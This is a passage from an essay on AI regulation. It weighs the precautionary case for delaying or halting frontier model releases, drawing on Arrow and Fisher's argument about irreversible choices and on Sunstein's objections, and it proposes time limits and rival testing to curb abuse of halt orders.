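For a catastrophe, most of these numbers are guesses, because there is no record of AI disasters from which to calculate the odds. A regulator who waited for such a record might not get it until the first disaster had happened. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a more general reason for caution in 1974. When better information is coming, a reversible choice is worth more relative to an irreversible one than a simple comparison of expected costs suggests. This adds to the value of waiting a month for more tests before publishing a model's weights, which cannot be undone.

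This argument is weaker for hosted models, although switching one off would not recover stolen weights. It also depends on officials learning something while they wait. If Cotra is right about the state of the science, a month without an investigation might leave them as uncertain as before, so officials who issue an order based on weak evidence should say what tests will follow and when.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strict precaution forbids inaction as well as action, because both carry risks. Germany decided to close its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident, and economists have estimated that the coal and gas burned in their place caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly through air pollution. Halting a model could likewise leave hospitals with security holes it would have found, or slow research on a disease, and the death of a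 patient waiting for a treatment is also irreversible. But Sunstein accepts giving extra weight to harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible, so his objection applies mainly to halting models over smaller dangers.

A more practical objection is that officials can find weak evidence against almost any frontier model. If they can stop a release because a model might help with a cyberattack, they can stop whichever company they dislike and truthfully cite a danger. Time limits on orders would reduce the damage. Officials should also have to run the same test on the model's closest rivals before extending an order. If the rivals fail too, stopping one company would protect few people, and officials would need to explain why the order does not cover the others.
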